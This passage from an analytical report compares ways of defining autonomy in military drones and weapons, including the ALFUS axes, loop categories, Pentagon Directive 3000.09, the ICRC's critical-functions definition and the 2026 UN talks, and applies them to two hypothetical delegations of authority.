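An aircraft in a level 5 group only needs to be at level 3. Five such aircraft, each taking 20 percent of a pilot's time, would fully occupy one pilot, yet the group would rank above a single aircraft that needed less than 5 percent of a pilot's time. So although shortening the scale made it easier to use, it did not solve the ranking problem.

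Government researchers met in July 2003 at a workshop that Clough attended. Participants presented five sets of autonomy levels, including the Air Force's, but agreed on none of them, according to the *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One participant suggested replacing the single scale with a vector, meaning a list of separate values.

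The workshop also considered how to rate a team. A single vehicle might have level 5 for mobility, level 3 for reconnaissance and level 4 for communication. The report recommends giving a section, a small unit of vehicles, its own level for something it does as a group, such as traveling in convoy, instead of listing the ratings of its vehicles. Two sections of identical vehicles could then have different levels if one had better software for working together.

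### ALFUS and its three axes

The workshop began a project called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) describes an early version with three tiers: subsystems, whole systems and systems of systems. Each tier has its own levels, so a sophisticated single vehicle would not be ranked on the same scale as a simple group.

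The working group later chose a different structure. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe the result of 17 workshops, which has three axes:

- **Human independence** covers how much of the mission people plan, how often they intervene, how hard they have to work and what kind of instructions they give.
- **Mission complexity** covers how many layers of tasks the mission contains, how closely vehicles must collaborate, and how much planning and understanding of the situation the mission demands.
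- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, weather, traffic, radio interference, enemy action and other conditions that make the work harder.

They added the second and third axes because needing no human help doesn't by itself make a machine highly autonomous. A washing machine needs no help during a cycle, so it would score high on human independence, but it would score low on the other two axes.

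The working group also proposed a general measure of environmental complexity, the ratio of possible choices to correct ones. If a robot has 20 possible moves and four of them would serve its mission, the ratio is 5. The ratio is 1 in an open field where every move is acceptable, and infinite where no move is. Huang and colleagues point out that a railway and a tunnel through rubble could both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through. They therefore add a rating for the difficulty of carrying out the correct choice.

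ALFUS deals with groups mainly through mission complexity. An analyst can break a military mission into tasks for a division, brigade, battalion, company, platoon and vehicle, then into the skills and movements of each vehicle. Missions that involve teams of teams generally score higher, but a lone vehicle can also have a complex mission. ALFUS gives the examples of driving through busy traffic and identifying a person in a large city. The drone that can recognize a face in a crowd therefore no longer has to rank below three drones in formation.

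The axes overlap. Enemy fire can make both a mission and an environment more complex, and the working group did not settle whether a mission becomes less complex when a person does part of it.

### An illustrative score

To score a mission, an analyst divides it into subtasks, rates each one on several metrics and averages its ratings. The analyst then combines the subtask averages into a score for the task above them, and so on up to the whole mission.

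The scores in the following example are invented. An analyst rates the mission complexity of the software in Delegation B on two equally weighted metrics.

| Subtask | Number of possible decisions | Collaboration | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign drones to sectors | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Put 50 targets in order | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Pass approved strikes to launchers | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mission scores (8 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 5.3. A second analyst divides the last subtask into four routine steps and gives each a score of 2. The mission now scores (8 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6, or about 3.7, although the software still controls the same force. A contractor who wanted a low score could get one by listing more routine steps.

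Taking the highest subtask score would avoid this, since both analysts would report 8. Huang and colleagues accept that a minimum or maximum may sometimes be better than an average. In their example, a vehicle with poor perception and sophisticated tactics should get the lower score because it cannot use tactics that depend on seeing well.

Weights cause another problem. In the working group's example, a subtask scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, and the second metric has a weight of 1.2. The group calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. A standard weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the group's method, two perfect scores of 10 would produce 11 on a ten-point scale. The group had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total.

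It did largely agree that a single number for all three axes would be too simple. A system scoring 5 on every axis has the same total as one scoring 2 for mission complexity, 5 for environment and 8 for human independence, but the two systems could be very different.

These problems limit ALFUS more as a way to measure autonomy than as a vocabulary for describing it. By 2007, standards for rescue robots and a Pentagon safety guide had begun to adopt or cite its terms. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) extended the terminology to search and rescue and to manufacturing.

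### Who chooses the group's goals?

The roadmap labels level 9 "group strategic goals", which could mean that a swarm chooses its own strategic goals, such as which part of a country to attack, or that it pursues goals a commander has assigned. In the second case, the swarm might decide only how to achieve a goal such as keeping enemy ships out of a bay.

The laboratory's chart supports the narrower meaning, since its entries for levels 8 and 9 describe strategic group goals as assigned. ALFUS also defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve the goals it has been given. Its list of human instructions runs from direct control of a motor, through routes, tasks, tactical goals and strategic goals, to a whole mission, which a person still provides.

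But a machine that pursues a broad goal has to choose narrower ones. If a commander tells a swarm to stop enemy landings in a bay, the swarm may have to decide whether to attack ships, radars or fuel depots first. These are tactical goals, which vehicles explicitly determine for themselves at level 9 of the laboratory's chart. A useful label would therefore name the most specific goal that a person had set. In this example, writing that the commander chose the bay and the software chose the targets would be much clearer than writing "level 9".

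Experiments on controlling several drones show how much the drones can still decide after a person sets their goal. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed a study in which one person supervised munitions that searched a wide area. The person set high-level goals, while the munitions detected targets and chose which munitions should act. The study estimated that one operator could manage up to eight munitions this way, assuming automation that was not yet in service.

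Choosing which munition in the group acts is a form of force authority, because it allocates weapons. If the chosen munition can attack without further approval, the group also has engagement authority. A person who sets only the goal has delegated both kinds of authority, at least for a group of eight weapons.

Cummings and colleagues describe the control of several vehicles as a set of nested loops. Each vehicle has an inner loop that keeps it moving safely and another that handles navigation. The operator directs the group through the top loop, a mission manager shared by all the vehicles. Software could run every inner loop without deciding which vehicle goes where, so it gains force authority only when the mission manager is automated. In 2007 the researchers thought automation generally could not do the reasoning the mission manager required, but the DASH tests have since shown that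 software can do some of it.

### Giving teamwork its own scale

Some designers avoid the ranking problem by rating teamwork separately. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), from an American air power research group, divides a drone's functions into three sets. Core functions keep it flying and navigating, mission functions operate its sensors and release its weapons, and teaming functions let it work with other aircraft. The framework rates autonomy features from 1 to 5, so a drone can be advanced at flying but basic at teamwork.

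This structure also separates weapon release from group coordination, which is close to the division between engagement authority and force authority. The match is imperfect because sensor management and weapon release are both mission functions. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* is more precise for this purpose because it gives allocation and weapon control their own levels.

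Other planners still combine group size with difficulty. The *UAST Roadmap*, a plan for testing unmanned systems, starts with single systems on simple missions in simple environments, then moves to teams on moderately complex missions, and then to collaborating systems on complex missions in complex environments. This order makes sense for building test ranges, but it has no obvious place for one vehicle on a very complex mission or many vehicles on a simple one.

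New scales keep appearing. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), from a drone company and the University of Pennsylvania, proposed levels of aerial autonomy and a definition of environmental complexity. They acknowledged that theirs was "yet another level definition" in a debate that began around 2002, and hoped the industry would agree on it.

### Delegations A and B

Applying these scales to the two delegations takes some judgment, because their designers had vehicles in mind. ALFUS defines an unmanned system as a powered physical system and excludes missiles, so the loitering munition in Delegation A qualifies only if an analyst classifies it as an unmanned aircraft rather than a missile. The planning software in Delegation B is not a physical system, but it could count as a supporting part of the drones it directs, or as what ALFUS calls a "logical" unmanned system, a category created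 for software such as the program that runs an automated factory.

The table assumes that both delegations qualify, and treats the force in Delegation B as a single group.

| Scale | Delegation A | Delegation B |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's roadmap | No higher than 4 | 6 or 7 |
| NASA's six levels | 4 | 5, if the drones work together |
| ALFUS: mission complexity | Low to middle | High for directing the force |
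| ALFUS: environmental complexity | Low on an empty road, higher in traffic | Varies along the coast |
| ALFUS: human independence | Near 10 after launch | About 7 for directing the force, 4 for strikes |

Delegation B ranks above Delegation A on the roadmap's scale but below it by degree of automation. A regulator who used the roadmap's levels would notice the planning software, but would also rank three drones in formation above the munition, even if the drones were unarmed. The level also shows that a decision covers a group, but not how large the group is.

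The laboratory's chart is harder to apply to Delegation A. The munition carries out an assigned plan by itself, which fits level 4, but it also chooses a target of opportunity, which the chart places at level 8. An analyst could report either level or one in between.

ALFUS describes Delegation A most fully. It is the only one of these scales that would reflect whether the road is empty or busy, which strongly affects the munition's risk to civilians. For Delegation B, the level depends on which part of the human independence scale the analyst uses. At two minutes each, the 50 approvals would take about 28 percent of a six-hour operation. That percentage corresponds to around level 7 in ALFUS, but human approval of decisions corresponds to around level 4.

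NASA's hands-on time counts only the pilot's attention, not that of other staff such as sensor operators, so it would not include the approving officer. Leaving out other staff is reasonable for a storm-tracking aircraft, but on an armed one, the person left out could be the one who decides whether to fire.

All these scales mainly grade what a system can do, but a level that applies to a particular phase of a mission can come closer to recording what the system is allowed to do. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an Air Force plan under which humans would still be able to change a drone's level of autonomy to suit the mission or phase. The commander could then set a lower level for attacking than for searching, and the record would show what the drone was allowed to do at each point.

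Outsiders would not have that record. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes inferring a system's level of autonomy from its visible behavior, which could help people who deal with a machine without access to its design. Behavior alone would reveal less about who or what authorized an action. An observer who saw 20 drones turn north could not tell whether software or an officer had sent them, and a munition attacking autonomously could look exactly like one whose operator had just approved the target.

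## Human in, on and out of the loop, and the Pentagon's weapons directive

People debating autonomous weapons usually classify them by what a person does while the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch popularized three categories in 2012. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only when a person tells it to. With a human on the loop, it can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it chooses and attacks targets without human input once someone has activated it.

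### One person can hold all three positions

As with Marra and McNeil's rules for drones, these labels are clear only if the speaker names the action that the loop covers. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop for choosing the target, but is out of the loop during the missile's flight if the pilot cannot call it back.

Delegation B could put one officer in all three positions at once. The officer approves every strike, so they are in the loop for attacks. If the software shows the officer its orders to the drone units and lets the officer cancel them, the officer is on the loop for deployment. If the software discards reports without anyone seeing them, the officer is out of the loop for deciding which information is relevant.

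A human on the loop also needs enough time to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to judge whether a target is valid, but the munition attacks 10 seconds after displaying it. The supervisor can stop the attack, but has to decide whether to do so before they have finished assessing the target.

### The directive's categories

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

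| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No | In |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Yes, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses | On |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses | Out |

Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify possible targets, show them to an operator, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire and home in on the target. An autonomous weapon can also select the target. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

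The directive's categories only roughly match the loop positions. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can stop it after launch, because a person selected its target. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks those it finds. Noah Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Some weapons are hard to classify because people disagree about how a force used them. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputed this and says that a human operator performs its precision strikes.

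The definitions also mix ability with intention. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users "intend" to employ only against targets an operator has selected. Tan's example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but operators have used it with a human making the final decision on each attack. A weapon like this could meet both definitions. The directive exempts it from senior review only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously.

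### The senior review and its exemptions

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before fielding.

In the first review, the officials check that the weapon's design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the area and time its users intend. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. In the second review, they look for test results under realistic conditions, adequate training and proof that technicians can reprogram the weapon quickly. Lawyers examine the weapon in both reviews.

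The Pentagon approves a weapon for particular uses. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review, so approval to attack ships at sea would not automatically cover trucks in a town. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or mass attacks, provided they target objects such as missiles rather than people. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include jamming. All these weapons still need testing and a legal review.

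Breaking Defense found that the 2023 edition had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits. It gained the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group to support the reviews. Human Rights Watch also saw no radical change and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

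The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Some officers have taken this to mean that a person must approve each attack. In 2021 Marc Pelini, a colonel in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this view "simply wrong".

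Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, makes the same correction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The drafters intentionally left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the directive. It requires an informed human decision before the use of force, but that decision can come well before the weapon finds its target. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research or prototypes.

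Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target without anyone being able to override it. Horowitz regards the authorization and the launch as human judgment, as they are for today's radar-guided missiles. The same reasoning applies to a future drone aircraft that a commander sends to hunt enemy bombers. An autonomous tank would be harder to approve because it would meet a greater variety of targets and circumstances.

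Horowitz thinks much of the confusion comes from mixing up the tactical loop, in which someone decides on a particular attack, with the operational loop, in which someone authorizes lethal force, approves the mission and sends forces into the field. Horowitz argues that a human is always responsible at the operational level, even if none is in the tactical loop, and would drop the language of loops.

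This establishes who is responsible for an attack, but not how much control that person had. Suppose one commander launches a missile that will search for two minutes, and another launches an aircraft that will search for six hours. Both decided to launch, but the second knows much less about what the weapon will encounter. The directive distinguishes the two cases only by the word "appropriate", which it does not define.

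The vagueness is deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings. This flexibility is useful because a rule strict enough for a tank in a city could prevent a ship from defending itself against 20 missiles. But although an inspector can test whether a weapon waits for approval, there is no comparable test for "appropriate" judgment.

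US nuclear policy is stricter. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the preparation of a decision, when planning and intelligence software may have great influence. The weapons directive contains no equivalent commitment for conventional forces.

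### How large can a target group be?

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and this phrase marks the hardest boundary in the directive. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank. An operator who orders a weapon to attack "any tank of this model in the valley" has therefore not selected a specific group, and the weapon is autonomous.

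The directive sets no maximum size for a target group. Size would be a poor test of autonomy, because a weapon sent against 40 tanks that an operator is watching may have less freedom than one sent to find a single tank that nobody has seen. A better test is whether the operator fixed the group's membership before the attack and whether the weapon can tell members from newcomers. If a vehicle that arrives after launch can become a target merely because it fits a description, the weapon is selecting the target.

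Tan shows how a group of targets can break up during a mission. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law of war.

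In a hypothetical case, tanks moving at 30 kilometers an hour could travel 10 kilometers in 20 minutes. They could then be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers, more than 12 times the search area in Delegation A. If the formation had ten tanks and five others of the same model were nearby, the swarm would have to distinguish the ten from the five. If it attacked any tank of that model, it would be attacking a type of target rather than that specific formation.

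The directive partly answers this in its definition of fire-and-forget munitions. Operators must use tactics that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, it can detect only the targets they selected. A seeker searching 314 square kilometers would be unlikely to meet that standard. A cautious commander would either require a new decision from an operator or send the swarm only after it had passed senior review as an autonomous weapon.

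Very large groups raise another problem, even when their membership is certain. An operator might list all 80 ships of an enemy fleet by name for a swarm that can recognize each one. The directive's examples suggest a smaller group whose members are close together, but its wording does not clearly exclude the fleet. Because the directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon rank selected targets and time its attacks, the swarm could decide which ships to strike first and how many drones to send against each. It would then exercise force authority across 80 engagements, even though the operator had selected the targets.

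Contractors and program managers also have an incentive to interpret "group" broadly, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. A revised directive could reduce this incentive by stating how long a selection stays valid and what a weapon must do when the group breaks up.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, over issues including the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. Tan treats the clash as evidence that the directive's definitions now matter to people outside the military.

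There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a supplier set limits. A developer may know a model's weaknesses better than its customer does, and may not want the model to choose targets if it makes errors that testing could miss. The directive would not resolve that concern, because it allows autonomous weapons that pass review. But a defense department answers to elected leaders and has its own lawyers and tests. It can object that a private company should not decide which lawful weapons a country uses, especially if the company could withdraw its product during a war.

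The effect of any such limit would depend on its wording. The directive defines "autonomous weapon system" but not "fully autonomous weapon", which could mean only weapons that nobody can stop or could also include those with a human on the loop. Under either meaning, a ban on using a model in fully autonomous weapons could still allow the model to run the planning software in Delegation B.

### The order to revise the directive

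President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the secretary of war, as the administration calls the secretary of defense, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, though it does not name Anthropic. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The AI must still be reliable and controllable, and the government is responsible for enforcing those requirements.

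In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. If officials applied this standard strictly to each weapon in flight, it would favor keeping a human on the loop and would be hard for a munition that sends nothing back after launch to meet. They could also apply it to a whole program, in which case correcting the software before the next mission might be enough.

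The 90 days ended on 3 September. Tan Jingjing (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the government had not published a new version by late September. No available source shows that it has published one since, so the 2023 categories are the latest public ones. Some of the new rules may stay secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

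Talks in Geneva earlier in September hint at the administration's preferences but do not show what the revision will contain. Xinhua, citing the Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed to remove several safeguards from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons, including requirements that weapons behave predictably and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the target review. The 2023 directive has provisions similar to some of those deleted, but a government can resist an international commitment and still keep a similar rule for its own forces.

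The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more of the weapons the directive governs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for unmanned forces should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress may impose its own definitions. A Senate panel has approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and a House proposal would classify AI used in planning.

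### The case for updating the definitions

Tan wants the Pentagon to keep the directive's basic structure but make two changes. The first is to clarify what counts as a specific target group. Tan somewhat overstates the uncertainty here, treating the exclusion of broad classes as only implied by the examples when the directive states it explicitly. The directive still has a real gap in the case of the scattered tanks, because it doesn't explain what happens to a valid group that later breaks up.

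The second change concerns AI that plans and coordinates. The company Scale AI uses "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear where such systems belong in the directive. Autonomy may come to lie in a network of weapons and software, and reviewing each weapon separately would then miss part of it.

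One objection is that the directive is a weapons policy, and extending it to planning could overload its reviewers with ordinary office software. A program that schedules fuel deliveries affects where forces can fight, but it hardly needs approval from three senior officials. The Pentagon could avoid overloading reviewers by writing a separate policy for software that assigns combat units, or by limiting the review to software whose orders take effect without a person's approval.

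### Delegations A and B under the directive

The munition in Delegation A is an autonomous weapon because its commander specifies a kind of vehicle and an area rather than a specific group of targets. The attack is lethal and is not a defense against incoming missiles, so no exemption applies and the munition needs both senior reviews. If an operator had a working stop button, the munition would be operator-supervised but would still need both reviews.

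Reviewers approve the design and its intended uses, not each launch, so a commander could launch the munition many times under one approval. But the directive forbids uses that the approval does not cover, which might stop a commander from sending a munition approved for empty roads into a busy town. This restriction resembles Delegation A's limits of 25 square kilometers and 30 minutes more closely than a level of automation does. The directive requires a weapon to respect limits on area and time but does not set the figures.

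In Delegation B, a human is in the loop for every strike. The munitions and missiles are semi-autonomous because they attack only targets that the officer has approved. The planning software is not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it.

An official could argue that software connected to launchers is part of a larger weapon system. The directive's rules on testing and human judgment would then apply, but the combined system would still be semi-autonomous, because such systems may rank selected targets and the officer keeps the final choice. Under either interpretation, the directive would not require senior review of Delegation B or require anyone to approve the decision to send 20 drones north.

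As in the four-stage model, the number of forces does not affect the category. A single approval could let all 36 munitions fly with the permissions in Delegation A.

Under Delegation B, a person controls each attack while software decides where most of the force goes. This also reverses the arrangement Horowitz describes, in which people send forces into the field and a weapon may then act alone. The June memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which implies that a person must remain answerable for the software's orders, but it does not require that person to read them before the drones move.

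## The Red Cross definition by critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions," selecting targets and attacking them. The definition resembles the Pentagon's, but the ICRC uses it to argue for international limits on the weapons. The ICRC's definition has shaped more than ten years of talks at the United Nations.

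### From four functions to two

Modern weapons automate many tasks, including navigation, communications and self-diagnosis, and most of this automation raises no legal or ethical concern. The ICRC uses the term "critical functions" for the tasks whose automation does raise concern. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the term to an ICRC expert meeting in March 2014, which listed four: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

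A year later the ICRC reduced the list to two functions by widening the meaning of "select". Its new definition, as quoted by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), describes a weapon that can "select (i.e. search for or detect, identify, track, select) and attack" targets without human intervention. In March 2016 the ICRC held a second expert meeting, on increasing autonomy in these functions. It had argued that experience with existing weapons could show where to set limits and how much human control the law and ethics require.

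The ICRC's *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) kept the two functions and explained how such a weapon works. Once a person has activated it, the weapon triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of a target. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said in a speech quoted by Defense One (2021) that such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user".

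The ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it wanted limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use near civilians. ICRC (2026) repeats the call for binding rules.

### The legal reason for focusing on attacks

Three rules of the law of war govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and reduce civilian harm. A drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may kill civilians these rules protect, while one that flies an inefficient route breaks none of them.

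The duty to check the target appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object under attack, not to a category. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a truck.

The ICRC suggests that the user must finish checking the target before activating the weapon. Sari thinks this is impossible if a commander launches the weapon before anyone has seen the target and the weapon finds it later. He divides the duty to check into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and establishing that this object is the one to attack. A commander can do much of this in advance, but the last part has to wait until the weapon finds an object.

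Nobody can judge proportionality without knowing what the target is, because judging it means weighing civilian harm against the target's value. Identifying the target is much easier in Roorda's example of a desert containing only tanks than on a public road.

### Which weapons the definition covers

The ICRC's definition does not mention artificial intelligence. A radar-guided gun from 1980 and a drone with the latest image recognition are both autonomous weapons if they select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone that takes off, navigates and searches by itself but waits for a person's order to fire is not an autonomous weapon under this definition. Governments can therefore apply the definition without measuring how sophisticated a machine is, which makes it easier to use than the Air Force Research Laboratory's levels or ALFUS.

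The Red Cross definition still leaves room for disagreement about old weapons. Defense One calls the Phalanx gun a rare existing example of an autonomous weapon. But in 2018 the United Kingdom told the UN talks that Phalanx only detects targets that fit its controller's settings, and does not both detect and select them based on its own reasoning. British officials and the ICRC agreed on what the gun does but interpreted "select" differently.

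Mines are another difficult case. A mine fires when its environment triggers it, so it fits Maurer's description. Sari excludes mines because a typical mine does not distinguish one target from another or make any choice. The UN talks have mostly left mines aside because another agreement already regulates them.

### Three meanings of "select"

Suppose a commander orders a munition to attack one military truck in a valley. The munition detects eight vehicles, finds that three match its profile for military trucks, and attacks the nearest of the three. "Selecting a target" could refer to any of these steps:

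- **Choosing a target type.** The commander decided on military trucks before launch.
- **Matching a profile.** The munition compared eight vehicles with a stored description and found three matches.
- **Picking one object among several.** The munition chose one of the three trucks.

Sari points out that if "select" includes the commander's choice of target type, selection is never fully automated, because a person has done part of it. If "select" covers only what happens after launch, selection can be fully automated, but the word then obscures how much the commander decided.

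Limiting "select" to choosing among several objects would exclude too much. Israel's Harpy drone compares radar signals with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match. If only one enemy radar is switched on, the Harpy still attacks on its own a target that no person has specified.

Sari prefers a broad meaning of "select" that includes both finding a target and the choices that lead to an attack. He would then ask which of these tasks people perform before launch and which they leave to the weapon. In the valley example, the commander chose the type of target and the area, and the munition performed the remaining tasks. A lawyer can learn more from this division of tasks than from the statement that "the weapon selects targets".

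"Identify" is even less clear. Sari finds five uses of it in the UN talks: detecting an object, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, writing the profile beforehand, and deciding that the law allows an attack on the object. A machine can match a profile without making any legal judgment, so a government that says its weapon "identifies lawful targets" could be describing very different abilities.

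### The definition in the UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and booby traps. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before governments set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the treaty's members told the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding.

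The group's wording changed repeatedly:

| Date | Functions a weapon must perform without human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Identification, selection or engagement |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | Select and engage |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage |
| September 2026 | Identify, select and engage, judged by what the system is capable of |

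The choice between "and" and "or" affects how many weapons the definition covers. With "or", a missile that only homes in on a target chosen by its operator might count, which worried governments that already use such missiles lawfully. With "and", a manufacturer can take a weapon out of the category by giving a person any one of the three functions. If "select" means final approval, an officer who approves every target without examining it would be enough to exclude the weapon.

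From 2015 to 2018, the ICRC treated identifying a target as part of selecting it, but in 2025 it proposed making "identify" a separate function again. Sari would return to "select and engage", with a broad meaning of "select", partly because this would make it harder to evade the definition by adding nominal human approval.

The August 2024 draft also included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read broadly, the phrase could have covered software that prepares target lists. The group removed it in November 2024.

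### The September 2026 text

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the new description, "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator.

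In a United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair explains that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. A weapon with both a supervised and an autonomous mode would therefore fit, whereas the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends partly on how users intend to use it.

The chair also explains that a weapon is not autonomous if the people behind an attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It can still be autonomous if they have named only a category of target and left the weapon to find members of it. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction.

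Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the new phrase, "operating together", may be much broader. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a program elsewhere might check it and another machine might fire, and these roles could change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new phrase could make the sensors and programs part of an autonomous weapon because they can contribute to an attack. They might then need the legal review that applies to new weapons. The chair said the two phrases meant the same thing, so it is unclear whether governments intended the broader meaning.

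### The November 2026 review conference

The report went to the treaty's review conference, which had to decide what the group should do next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. In it, Russia says that existing law applies in full to these weapons, that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria argues that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining issues.

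Support for a new treaty was broad. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the existing treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can prevent agreement.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Members instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

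Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The September description is therefore still a non-binding working text.

### Meaningful human control

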